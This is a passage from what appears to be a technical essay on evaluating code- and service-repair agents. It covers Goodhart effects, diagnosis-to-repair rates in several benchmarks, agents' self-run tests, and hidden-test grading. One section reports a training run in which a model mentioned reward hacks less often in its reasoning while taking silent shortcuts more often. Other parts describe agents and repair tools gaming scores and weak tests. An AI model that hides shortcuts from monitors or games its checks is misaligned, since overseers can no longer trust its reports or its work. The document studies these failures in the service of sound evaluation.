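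For example, suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between collecting evidence about a defect and repairing it. It spends e hours on evidence and r hours on repair, with e + r ≤ 10. The evaluator's score is √e, while the work is worth √e + 3√r to the user, so evidence has some value of its own, but the repair matters more. Because of the square roots, each additional hour on the same activity adds less than the hour before.

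The split is best for the user when moving a little time from one activity to the other no longer helps. Extra time adds value at a rate of 1/(2√e) when spent on evidence and 3/(2√r) when spent on repair. These rates are equal when r = 9e, which gives one hour for evidence and nine for repair. The score, however, keeps rising as time moves from repair to evidence, until no time is left for repair.

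| Hours on evidence | Hours on repair | Score √e | Value √e + 3√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 9.35 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 7.84 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the first row, the agent leaves one hour unused. Spending that hour on evidence raises both the score and the value, so an evaluator who compared only the first two rows would conclude that the score works. After that, every extra hour spent on evidence is taken from the repair. The split with the highest score is worth 3.16, less than a third of the best possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same pattern in a content recommendation example, where optimizing two of four attributes helps the user at first and later does harm.

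When the theorem is applied to real repair agents, its most important assumption is that the omitted attribute competes with the others for limited resources. Agents have limits on time, tokens and steps, so writing a fourth test may leave less for the fix. But an agent that finishes well within its budget can add tests without giving up anything. Gathering some kinds of evidence also reduces the work of repair. If an hour of diagnosis saves three hours of failed patches, an agent with a fixed budget gets more repair done by diagnosing first. The toy case leaves out this saving, and how often it occurs is an empirical question.

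The theorem also describes the result of optimizing the score completely. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one optimizes much less, and may never get past the second row of the table. The theorem therefore shows where continued optimization leads, but not how many repairs a particular team will lose.

Leaving the repair out of the score is not always a mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state in Theorem 1 may be optimal. If the value in the toy case were 3e + r, spending all ten hours on evidence and none on repair would also be best for the user. A team that wants agents only to diagnose faults, and leaves the fixing to its engineers, is in roughly this position, so a score without a repair term can be sensible for it.

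The possible loss depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the toy case, the lower limit is zero hours of repair, but Theorem 2 covers limits that can be much lower. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that within the available resources, an unlimited amount of one attribute cannot make up for an unlimited loss of another. Under this condition, for any chosen level of utility, full optimization pushes utility to that level or below if the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is a reason to check a repair agent's work for damage as well as for the repair, because an agent can do worse than leave a defect alone, as the one that regenerated a data file in Hsu and colleagues' experiment did.

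Including the repair in the toy score makes a large difference even if its weight is wrong. With √e + √r as the score, the best split is five hours each, which is worth 8.94. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze another remedy, in which the person changes the proxy at regular intervals after seeing how the machine has allocated its resources. An evaluator could similarly check from time to time whether repairs have fallen and revise the score if they have.

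### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart effects

The toy case is one of several ways a score and its goal can diverge under optimization pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose formula for the benign case appeared earlier, classify these ways by considering only cases that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold.

| Effect | What happens to the expected goal | What happens to the correlation among high scores |
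|---|---|---|
| None | approaches its maximum | remains positive |
| Benign | approaches its maximum | approaches zero |
| Weak | stays below some level short of its maximum | not part of the definition |
| Strong | approaches its minimum | not part of the definition |

If the Goodhart effect is benign, selecting repair agents for higher scores still brings more repairs. If it is weak, repairs level off below what is possible while the score keeps rising. If it is strong, the highest-scoring runs contain almost no repairs. Every strong effect also meets the definition of a weak one. An earlier formalization, which Majka and El-Mhamdi build on, instead used "weak" for the loss of correlation.

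Which effect occurs depends on whether the goal is related to the discrepancy between score and goal, and on how common extreme values of each are. Extreme values become rare much faster in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, than in a heavy-tailed one.

If they are independent, the tails decide the matter:

- With a heavy-tailed goal and a light-tailed discrepancy, there is no Goodhart effect, because very high scores mostly come from very good results.
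- If both tails are light, the effect is benign.
- With a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, the effect is weak, and it gets worse as the discrepancy's tail gets thicker.
- If both tails are heavy, the result depends on their relative shape.

A relationship between goal and discrepancy can change this, although the earlier formula for normal distributions, which allows for a covariance c, still gives a benign effect. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the goal has a light tail, the discrepancy has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is then approximately

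(η / m)^(b − 1),

where η sets the scale of the discrepancy and b the shape of its tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4. With b = 5, which means a lighter tail, it divides the goal by 16. So a lighter tail makes the decline faster here, whereas under independence a thicker tail did the damage. An evaluator who knows only how often the score is badly wrong therefore does not know enough. It also matters whether the large errors fall on runs that repaired nothing.

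Among the effort splits that use all ten hours, the one with the highest score has the lowest value, which resembles a strong effect. RigorScore cannot exceed 1, so results about ever higher thresholds do not strictly apply to it. But step 3 of the procedure covers a similar problem for bounded scores. If a run without a repair can reach the top of the range, the formula allows the best-scoring runs to contain no repairs at all.

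Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization a score will tolerate. The discrepancy between what developers want and what they specify usually has no known mathematical form, so they consider a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default under heavy optimization. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

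The mathematics doesn't show that the strong effect is the default. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove it for one constructed distribution, and not knowing the form of a discrepancy doesn't make the worst form likely. Evaluating a repair agent is also easier than specifying human preferences in general, because people can count the repairs in a fresh sample of patches. That count can show that a developer has passed the breaking point, though it can't predict where that point is.

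### Training pressure on a model's written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a training run that shows this kind of separation. The training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google looked at how often the model used reward hacks, which are ways to get a high grade without doing the task as intended, and how often it mentioned them. In a repair task, the special case for 2024 would be a reward hack.

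Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

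If the 26 percent increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took silently would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61 percent improvement while the behavior got worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, because the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, and training could have increased hacking for other reasons. The result also comes from one small run, and Google inferred the shortcuts from features of the solutions.

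If part of a score depends on the agent's own account of its work, the agent may raise its score without getting better at repairing code. RigorBench, for instance, gives credit for a plan if the file has at least 50 characters, not counting spaces, and contains words relevant to the task. This excludes empty plans, but a model can learn to write a suitable file without changing how it repairs code. Penalizing an agent whenever it admits that it is unsure of its fix could also make such admissions less common without reducing the number of faulty fixes.

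According to the report text quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This is meant to keep the written reasoning useful for detecting misbehavior. The same precaution makes sense for a repair evaluation. If a developer wants to use written diagnoses to find out why repairs fail, the score used in training should not reward or penalize their wording.

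## Measuring how well diagnosis and self-run tests predict a repair

A process score with no repair term could still be useful if the evidence it counts predicted a repair. To check this, an evaluator must compare how often a repair follows when the evidence is present with how often one follows when it is missing. If 75 percent of runs end in a repair whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, a right diagnosis does not predict a repair.

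### Repairs after right and wrong diagnoses

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for agents that repair running services. The benchmark injects a fault, such as a wrong network port, into a live application made up of many small services. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then a signal that it has finished its repair. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times.

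A language model grades the agent's diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault in detail and got the extent of the failure right. A diagnosis passes with a score of at least 7/9. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this grader agreed with a human expert on 95. A separate program grades the repair by checking whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy again. The agent never learns whether its diagnosis was right.

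Each agent worked both with and without noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another service briefly restarting. Stratus is built for this kind of work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Noise | Diagnosis right | Repaired after right diagnosis | Repaired after wrong diagnosis | Repaired overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | no | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
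| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 51.5% | 77.0% | 44.3% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | no | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 40.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | yes | 38.1% | 69.9% | 24.6% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | no | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 75.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 62.6% | 85.8% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | no | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 63.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | yes | 59.3% | 77.5% | 39.1% | 61.9% |

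Agents repaired the service in 68 to 89 percent of the runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent of the runs with a wrong one. A correct diagnosis therefore predicts a repair but does not guarantee one, and agents often repair the service without it.

Clark and colleagues saw two ways agents succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. Some recognized a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. An agent that forms a new hypothesis may know the true cause by the end of the run, but its diagnosis still counts as wrong because the agent submitted it before starting the repair.

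### How many repairs a better diagnosis brings

Every repaired run had either a right diagnosis or a wrong one, so the overall repair rate is the sum of two parts. If d is the share of runs with a right diagnosis, then

repair rate = d · P(repair given right diagnosis) + (1 − d) · P(repair given wrong diagnosis).

For Codex without noise, this gives 0.700 × 0.762 + 0.300 × 0.346 = 0.637, which matches the 63.7 percent in the table. The other rows also match, apart from rounding.

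Suppose an agent repairs 75 percent of faults when its diagnosis is correct and 45 percent when it is not, which are rates within the ranges that Clark and colleagues found. If the diagnosis is correct in half of the runs (d = 0.5), the agent repairs 60 percent of the faults. If a developer raises d to 0.8 and the two conditional rates stay the same, the agent repairs 69 percent. The 30-point increase in correct diagnoses adds only 9 points to the repair rate, because each point adds 0.30 points, the difference between the two conditional rates. Even if the diagnosis were correct in every run, the agent would repair only 75 percent of the faults.

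The formula is exact for past runs, since it sorts the repairs into two groups and adds them up. Using it to predict the effect of a change in d also requires the conditional rates to stay the same. They may not, because they are not causal effects. As with clear bug reports and reproductions, an easy fault can lead to both a correct diagnosis and a repair, even if the diagnosis contributes nothing to the repair.

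Suppose an agent works on 200 faults, diagnoses 100 correctly and repairs 75 of those. It also repairs 45 of the other 100, for a total of 120. A developer then improves the agent so that it correctly diagnoses 60 of the faults it used to misdiagnose. If these are hard faults that the agent still repairs only 45 percent of the time, the total remains 120. The repair rate after a correct diagnosis drops from 75 percent to 64 percent, because there are now 160 correctly diagnosed faults and the agent repairs 102 of them. The formula with the old rates would have predicted 138 repairs in total.

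The runs with noise show that such predictions can be unreliable. Noise lowered the share of right diagnoses by ten points for both Claude Code and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. The formula, using the conditional rates from the quiet runs, predicts repair rates of about 73 percent for Claude Code and 76 percent for Stratus, each about three points lower than without noise. Claude Code repaired 76.3 percent, about the same as before, but Stratus fell to 61.1 percent. Each figure comes from 270 runs, so Stratus made 47 fewer repairs with noise, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Noise affected Stratus's repairs in some way that the diagnosis score did not capture.

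The rates also depend on the kind of fault. Thirteen of the problems involve faults that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing disk reads or overloads that sustain themselves. The published percentages imply that Claude Code, without noise, repaired the fault in 11 of 15 such runs after a right diagnosis and 18 of 24 after a wrong one, so the diagnosis did not predict the repair. These numbers are small, but the conditional rates will probably change if an evaluator changes the mix of faults.

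Rewarding the diagnosis can shift them further. An agent may learn to include the details covered by the grader's questions, or spend time on the diagnosis that it needed for the repair. Either would raise d and lower the rate of repair after a right diagnosis. More careful diagnosis could instead lead to better repairs, which would raise that rate. An evaluator can check which way the rate moves by recounting all four combinations of right or wrong diagnosis and successful or failed repair after every round of optimization. To measure the causal effect of a correct diagnosis on repair, the evaluator can provide one in a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the repair rates of the two halves.

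### When the diagnosis is right and the repair still fails

If agents already diagnose nearly every fault correctly, the repair rate depends almost entirely on what they do next. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 incidents in a demonstration web shop. A model received logs, system events and measurements, and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a recovery plan. A plan consists of an operation, a target and any further details the operation needs, such as a new memory limit. It is valid if it matches one of the plans the researchers accepted for that incident.

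The best models, which retrieved related material, named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents, but only 36.8 to 60.3 percent of their plans were valid. Even when a model got both the service and the fault type right, 39.5 to 62.0 percent of its plans were invalid. The most successful model, GLM, got both right in 99.7 percent of incidents, so improving its diagnosis by this measure could add almost no repairs.

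Qi and colleagues also gave the correct service and fault type to a fixed rule that prescribes one action for each type of fault, such as restarting a service that has crashed. The rule's plans were valid in 59.9 percent of incidents, almost the same as GLM's. Plans can fail after a correct diagnosis partly because this kind of diagnosis leaves out details the repair needs. "Memory pressure in the cart service" is a correct label, but it does not include the new memory limit. SREGym's grader requires more detail, so a correct diagnosis in SREGym leaves less for the agent to work out. Conditional rates from two benchmarks are comparable only if a "correct diagnosis" means about the same thing in both.

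Some of the gap may also come from how the benchmark defines a valid plan. None of the five models with retrieval produced a valid plan for any of the 96 incidents involving DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. These incidents account for 96 of GLM's 120 invalid plans. In the runs that Qi and colleagues examined more closely, the plans often left out the dependency to be repaired. All five models may have failed because they lack the same skill, but an evaluator should also check whether the benchmark's criteria for a valid plan are too narrow.

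In a replay on a live system, the researchers injected all 302 faults again and carried out the plans of one model, Qwen. They counted a case as recovered if the plan was valid and the service became healthy. All 146 valid plans restored the service. Invalid plans could not count as recoveries under this rule, so the replay confirms that valid plans repair the service, but not that invalid plans fail to repair it.

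A diagnosis can also concern the agent's own behavior. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 257 tasks that agents had failed at the first attempt, 102 from SWE-bench and the rest from office workflows and cloud services. Its system, PROBE, used the record of each failed run to diagnose why the agent had failed and guide one more attempt. Typical causes were submitting without verifying the result or repeating an action that didn't work. PROBE's diagnosis matched the cause that two engineers had assigned in 168 cases (65 percent), but the agents succeeded on the retry in only 56 (22 percent).

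Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the 56 recoveries followed a matching diagnosis, so the recovery rates with and without a matching diagnosis are unknown. But in failures around producing or submitting the patch, the agents recovered 15 cases and only 12 diagnoses matched, so at least 3 recoveries followed a diagnosis that did not match. Across all categories, then, at most 53 of the 168 matching diagnoses (32 percent) were followed by a recovery.

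The cloud-service tasks show that the form of the guidance also matters. PROBE and a simpler summary of the run each matched the assigned cause in 22 of 49 cases, but agents recovered 15 cases with PROBE's guidance and 8 with the summary. PROBE's guidance specifies what to revisit, what to do, how to verify the result and when not to stop. Because the diagnosis scores were identical, an evaluator could not have used them to predict which system leads to more repairs.

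### Locating, acting and repairing under pressure

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested agents in a harder setting, with about sixty faults injected over an hour. Each fault stays active for four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it, and around six are active at once. The agent gets a turn every two minutes. For each fault, the benchmark records whether the agent linked an alert to it (a = 1), located it by naming the exact service and the faulty artifact (b = 1), and repaired it while it was still active (c = 1). Otherwise the value is 0. The score is

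100 × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3,

and it is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation.

By the calculation in the previous section, an agent that links and locates every fault but repairs none scores 66.7. An agent that links and repairs every fault but never names the exact cause scores 33.3, because a repair counts only if the agent has first located the fault correctly. The table gives results for five of the methods. Runbook follows fixed rules without a language model.

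| Method and model | Linked | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |

Keep-agent has the highest score of any method but repaired less than 2 percent of the faults. ORBIT repaired none and still outscored Codex, which had one of the highest repair rates. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults. Only the repair column shows how many faults each agent fixed, and the differences there are too small to support a ranking.

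Tian and colleagues also recorded how far each agent got with every fault, which is more useful for improving an agent than the total. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 located 34 percent of the faults but took no action on them. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, linked alerts to 47 percent of the faults and went no further, and it acted on another 23 percent without repairing them. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted a service with an active fault but never repaired that fault. Better diagnosis would not help much in those cases, because the agent had found the right service but applied the wrong remedy.

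Time pressure explains part of the low repair rate. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two configuration changes and a rejected patch before it chose the correct remedy, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault. In short runs with only five faults, all active until the end, ReAct repaired 50 percent of them. It located only 20 percent, so it must have repaired many without naming the cause in the required form. These short runs also differed from the long ones in other ways. Tian and colleagues used inexpensive models, so the figures are not an upper limit on what agents can do, but they show that a rate of repair after diagnosis measured with one fault at a time may not hold when there are several at once.

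### What an agent's passing test can prove

Agents that repair code often test their own patches, but evaluators have reason to be cautious about treating a pass as evidence of a repair. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, analyzed runs with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 SWE-bench tasks. Among the tasks for which SWE-agent produced a patch, 17 to 26 percent had a patch that passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the official tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, the figure was 4 to 5 percent. The reproduction tests triggered the defect in only 41 to 57 percent of tasks.

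A test that passes on the patched code is informative about the defect only if it would have failed on the old code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, built a method called BSG-VA to check this for every test an agent runs. The letters B, S and G stand for the buggy code, the agent's candidate at that moment and the gold patch. The method has four steps:

1. **Capture the check.** Once the agent has edited the program's own code for the first time, the system records each command that validates something, along with its result and the exact state of all files. This includes the project's tests, scripts that the agent wrote, and commands whose output the agent inspects.
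2. **Isolate the test.** The system separates the agent's test files, helper scripts and test data from its changes to the program. Otherwise, the fix would travel with the test, and the old code would no longer be old.
3. **Replay it.** The system runs the same command on the buggy code, the candidate and the gold patch, each time in a fresh environment with only the test material added.
4. **Assign a role.** The results place each check in one of seven categories.

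In the day counter example, suppose an agent gives February 29 days in every year divisible by 4 except century years, leaving out even 2000, which is a leap year. It also makes the function raise an error if the second date comes before the first, whereas the old code and the gold patch return a negative number. The table lists the seven roles, with checks this agent might run and the number of checks Xu and Wu found in each role in their experiment. Unless the table gives other dates, the example checks count the days from 28 February to 1 March.

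| Role | Results | Example check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-aligned, discriminating | passes for the agent, fails on buggy code, passes on gold patch | 2024 gives 2 | 1,007 | 27.0% |
| Candidate-specific | passes for the agent, fails on buggy code and gold patch | reversed dates raise an error | 370 | 9.9% |
| Regression-only | passes on all three versions | 2023 gives 1 | 1,141 | 30.6% |
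| Misleading | passes for the agent and on buggy code, fails on gold patch | 2000 gives 1 | 30 | 0.8% |
| Diagnostic negative | does not pass for the agent | 2000 gives 2 | 797 | 21.4% |
| Not comparable | passes for the agent, but a replay on buggy code or gold patch gives no usable result | a test calls a function that only the agent's patch contains | 370 | 9.9% |
| Flaky | passes for the agent but not when replayed on the same candidate | a test depends on the order of random events | 15 | 0.4% |

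A discriminating check is evidence about the defect, but it does not prove that the patch is correct. The agent in the example has such a check for 2024, but its function still gives the wrong result for 2000.

A candidate-specific check also distinguishes the buggy code from the candidate patch, but it would reject the developers' fix. Such checks made up 27 percent of those that failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate. An evaluator who used agents' tests to judge other patches would therefore risk rejecting good ones. The evaluator would need a gold patch to tell these checks from gold-aligned ones, but not to find checks that also pass on the buggy code.

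### How often agents rely on uninformative tests

Xu and Wu applied the method to 110 tasks, half from a curated part of SWE-bench and half from a collection of more recent issues. The model gpt-5.6-sol worked on each task twice under each of three conditions. Of the 660 planned runs, 643 finished, and the finished runs contained 3,730 checks.

In 2,548 cases, which Xu and Wu call positive comparable events, the check passed and the replays allowed a comparison. In 46.0 percent of these, the check also passed on the buggy code, so it could not distinguish the defect from its repair. That percentage alone is no reason to lower an agent's score. Checking that 2023 still gives 1 is sensible, and a careful agent that reruns many old tests will have a high share of such checks.

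In 23.8 percent of runs under ordinary conditions, the agent submitted a patch after at least one positive comparable check, but none of these checks could have detected the defect. In another 72.9 percent, at least one check failed on the buggy code and passed with the candidate patch. A grader that accepts any passing test as evidence would credit both groups equally.

These figures may make the agents look less thorough than they were. The count starts at the first edit to the program, so it leaves out an agent that reproduced the failure before editing and did not rerun that check. Tests that call a newly added function are also excluded as not comparable, although some may have been good. The roles depend on the gold patch, which can be incomplete or only one of several valid fixes.

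Better evidence was associated with more repairs. Xu and Wu fitted one statistical model to predict official resolution from characteristics of the task, and another that also used the quality of the agent's evidence. They tested both on projects not used for fitting. Including evidence quality raised the AUROC from 0.521 to 0.694. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen resolved run above a randomly chosen unresolved one, so guessing gives 0.5.

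The quality of the evidence therefore has some predictive value, whereas RigorBench's process score correlated only weakly with outcomes across tasks. But even with the evidence, the model ranks about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. The task characteristics alone predicted barely better than guessing, which suggests that they captured little of what makes a task hard. Agents may write both better tests and better patches on easy tasks, so the improvement to 0.694 could still partly reflect difficulty.

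### Better tests without a measurable gain in repairs

In the same experiment, Xu and Wu went beyond prediction by varying what the agents knew about their tests across three conditions. In the baseline condition, agents received no messages. In the reminder condition, they received a general message after a passing check, asking them to consider whether it was sensitive to the reported behavior. In the feedback condition, the system ran the check on the buggy code and told the agent the result. Running the check on the buggy code does not require the gold patch, so developers could do the same with a new defect.

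| | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch submitted on uninformative checks alone | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one check that distinguishes old code from candidate | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Officially resolved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, feedback lowered the share of runs that ended with only uninformative checks by 7.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The share of runs with at least one distinguishing check rose by 7.4 points. Both effects are smaller than the 10 points that Xu and Wu chose beforehand as the smallest effect of practical interest, but both confidence intervals include 10.

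The official resolution rate was 0.5 points higher with feedback than with the reminder, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.7. A developer who tracked only test quality would have seen clear progress from the baseline to the feedback condition, even though the number of resolved tasks stayed about the same.

This does not prove that better tests are useless for repair. Suppose a distinguishing check raised the chance of resolving a task by 30 points. If the share of runs with such a check rose by 7.4 points, the resolution rate should rise by only about 2.2 points, which is well within the interval and too small for this experiment to detect. An evaluator who wants to know whether better evidence leads to repairs needs enough runs to detect the small change in resolution rate that the formula predicts, not just the change in the evidence.

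Xu and Wu repeated the experiment on 20 of the tasks with two variations. In the first, the same model had to submit a plan before starting and go through a verification phase before submitting its patch. With these requirements, 8.3 percent of baseline runs ended on uninformative checks alone, compared with 18.9 percent on the same tasks without them. This left little for feedback to improve, and the estimated advantage of feedback over the reminder was 3.1 points, with an interval that includes zero.

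The second variation used another model, gpt-5.6-terra, without the required plan. Here, 40.5 percent of baseline runs ended on uninformative checks alone. The reminder lowered this by 7.5 points. Feedback brought no detectable further gain, and the interval for the difference extends about 19 points on either side of the estimate. Both models come from one company, and 20 tasks are too few to settle whether the effect of feedback carries over. Baseline rates ranged from 8.3 to 40.5 percent, which is reason enough to measure the value of self-run tests again whenever the model or its required workflow changes.

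## Grading a patch with hidden tests

If an agent misreads an issue and then writes its own tests, the patch and the tests may share the mistake. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench avoid this by using hidden tests that the project's developers wrote. The grade can still be wrong, because the tests cover a limited set of inputs and sometimes require behavior the issue doesn't specify.

### What the two kinds of tests establish

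If a fail-to-pass test passes on the patched code, the program now gives the expected result in a case where the original code did not. Other inputs affected by the same defect may still fail, and the expected result may not follow from the issue. The developers wrote the test for their own fix, so it may require a function name or a message that only their fix uses.

If a pass-to-pass test still passes, the patch has preserved one piece of existing behavior. Behavior that no test checks may have changed, even if a test runs the changed lines. Wu and colleagues note that coverage shows which code a test reached, while the test's assertions determine whether it would detect a wrong result. They recommend reporting the two kinds of results separately instead of only a single "resolved" label.

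The table shows the results of four possible tests on the original day counter and three patches. One patch has the special case for 2024, one adds a leap day every fourth year, and one implements the full leap-year rule. Each test checks the number of days counted from 28 February to 1 March.

| Test | Type | Original code | Special case for 2024 | Every fourth year | Leap-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
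| 2024 gives 2 | fail-to-pass | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| 2023 gives 1 | pass-to-pass | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| 2028 gives 2 | fail-to-pass | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| 2100 gives 1 | pass-to-pass | passes | passes | fails | passes |

All three patches pass a suite with only the first two tests, although only the last patch is correct. The special case correctly gives 60 days from 1 February to 1 April 2024. Adding more dates from 2024 would not expose it, but adding one date in 2028 would.

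The test for 2100 passes on the original code, which never counts a leap day, so it is a pass-to-pass test. The patch that adds a leap day every fourth year fails this test. Pass-to-pass tests can therefore detect a faulty repair if they use inputs close to the defect, as well as damage to unrelated functions.

### How early repair programs passed their tests

In 2015, Qi and colleagues showed how little a passing test suite can prove by re-examining three repair programs. GenProg, the best known, randomly altered a faulty C program, mostly by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and kept the variants that passed the most tests. RSRepair and AE used other search methods. Qi and colleagues reran the published patches on the tests they had supposedly passed, then analyzed whether those that did pass were correct. They also built Kali, which can only remove functionality.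 It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or always false, or makes a function return early.

| Program | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | new program | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's count fell from 55 to 18 because of errors in the software that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the grader ran the test script with the patched version of PHP and read only part of the exit code, so a patch could pass by crashing the script. Of the 196 PHP patches that GenProg's evaluation had accepted, 29 were plausible.

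The further drop from 18 to 2 came from weak tests. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. Often, one test exercised the faulty case of a feature and no test used the feature normally, so removing the feature made the suite pass. Some patches left programs unable to handle ordinary input. One group of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which brought back an old security hole.

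Kali did at least as well as the other programs, with fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect. Deletion is sometimes the correct fix. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developers had also just deleted an if statement. But a program that can only remove code should not match one meant to repair it, so Kali's result shows that these tests rewarded little beyond removal.

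Qi and colleagues wrote a test exposing the fault in each incorrect patch they analyzed, so the verdicts do not depend on opinion alone. They then corrected the test scripts, added these tests and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it found no patches.

Better tests thus made the measurement more accurate but did not make GenProg better at repair. One likely reason is that GenProg could construct very few correct patches. Another repair program could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could construct only 3 of those. A language model can write code that appears nowhere in the project, so better tests might improve its repairs more. That would be a separate benefit from more accurate grading.

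### Separate tests for repair and evaluation

In GenProg's evaluation, the same tests guided the search and judged the result. Smith, Barr and colleagues used separate tests for each purpose in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015. They collected 998 faulty programs that students submitted in an introductory C course. The instructor's own solutions to the six assignments were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text. The tool KLEE generated the other from the instructor's solution, with some additions by hand, so that it covered every branch of the code.

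GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) used the instructor's tests to try to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one of them. Smith and colleagues then ran the held-out generated tests on every patch that passed the instructor's tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75.0 percent of the held-out tests, and the average was 68.7 percent for GenProg and 72.1 percent for TrpAutoRepair. At least half of the patches therefore failed a quarter or more of the held-out tests, even though all of them counted as successful repairs under the instructor's tests.

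A student's function for the median of three numbers failed when the third number was the median and the second was smaller than the first. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg six generated tests and kept the instructor's seven for evaluation. GenProg produced a patch that usually returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has such an input, (2, 0, 1), and its median is the third number. The patch passed all six tests, but it returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), when the median of both is 6. The patched function passed one of the instructor's tests that the original had failed, but failed two that the original had passed.

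More generally, if a program already passed most of its tests, both tools tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed. Patches built with a more complete test suite did better on the held-out tests, but making patches as small as possible did not help.

The students' final versions also failed many held-out tests, and the difference from the tools was not statistically significant. The students never saw the instructor's tests, but after each submission they learned how many had passed. They may have stopped once enough tests passed, or misunderstood the assignment. In either case, having a human author and hiding the test code did not ensure that a passing patch was correct.

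The percentages come from tiny programs and old tools, so they do not predict how often current agents submit wrong patches. The method still applies, because a test that helped to select a patch can't be independent evidence that the patch is correct.

### What OpenAI found in two benchmarks

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, in August 2024. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, but many flaws remained. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

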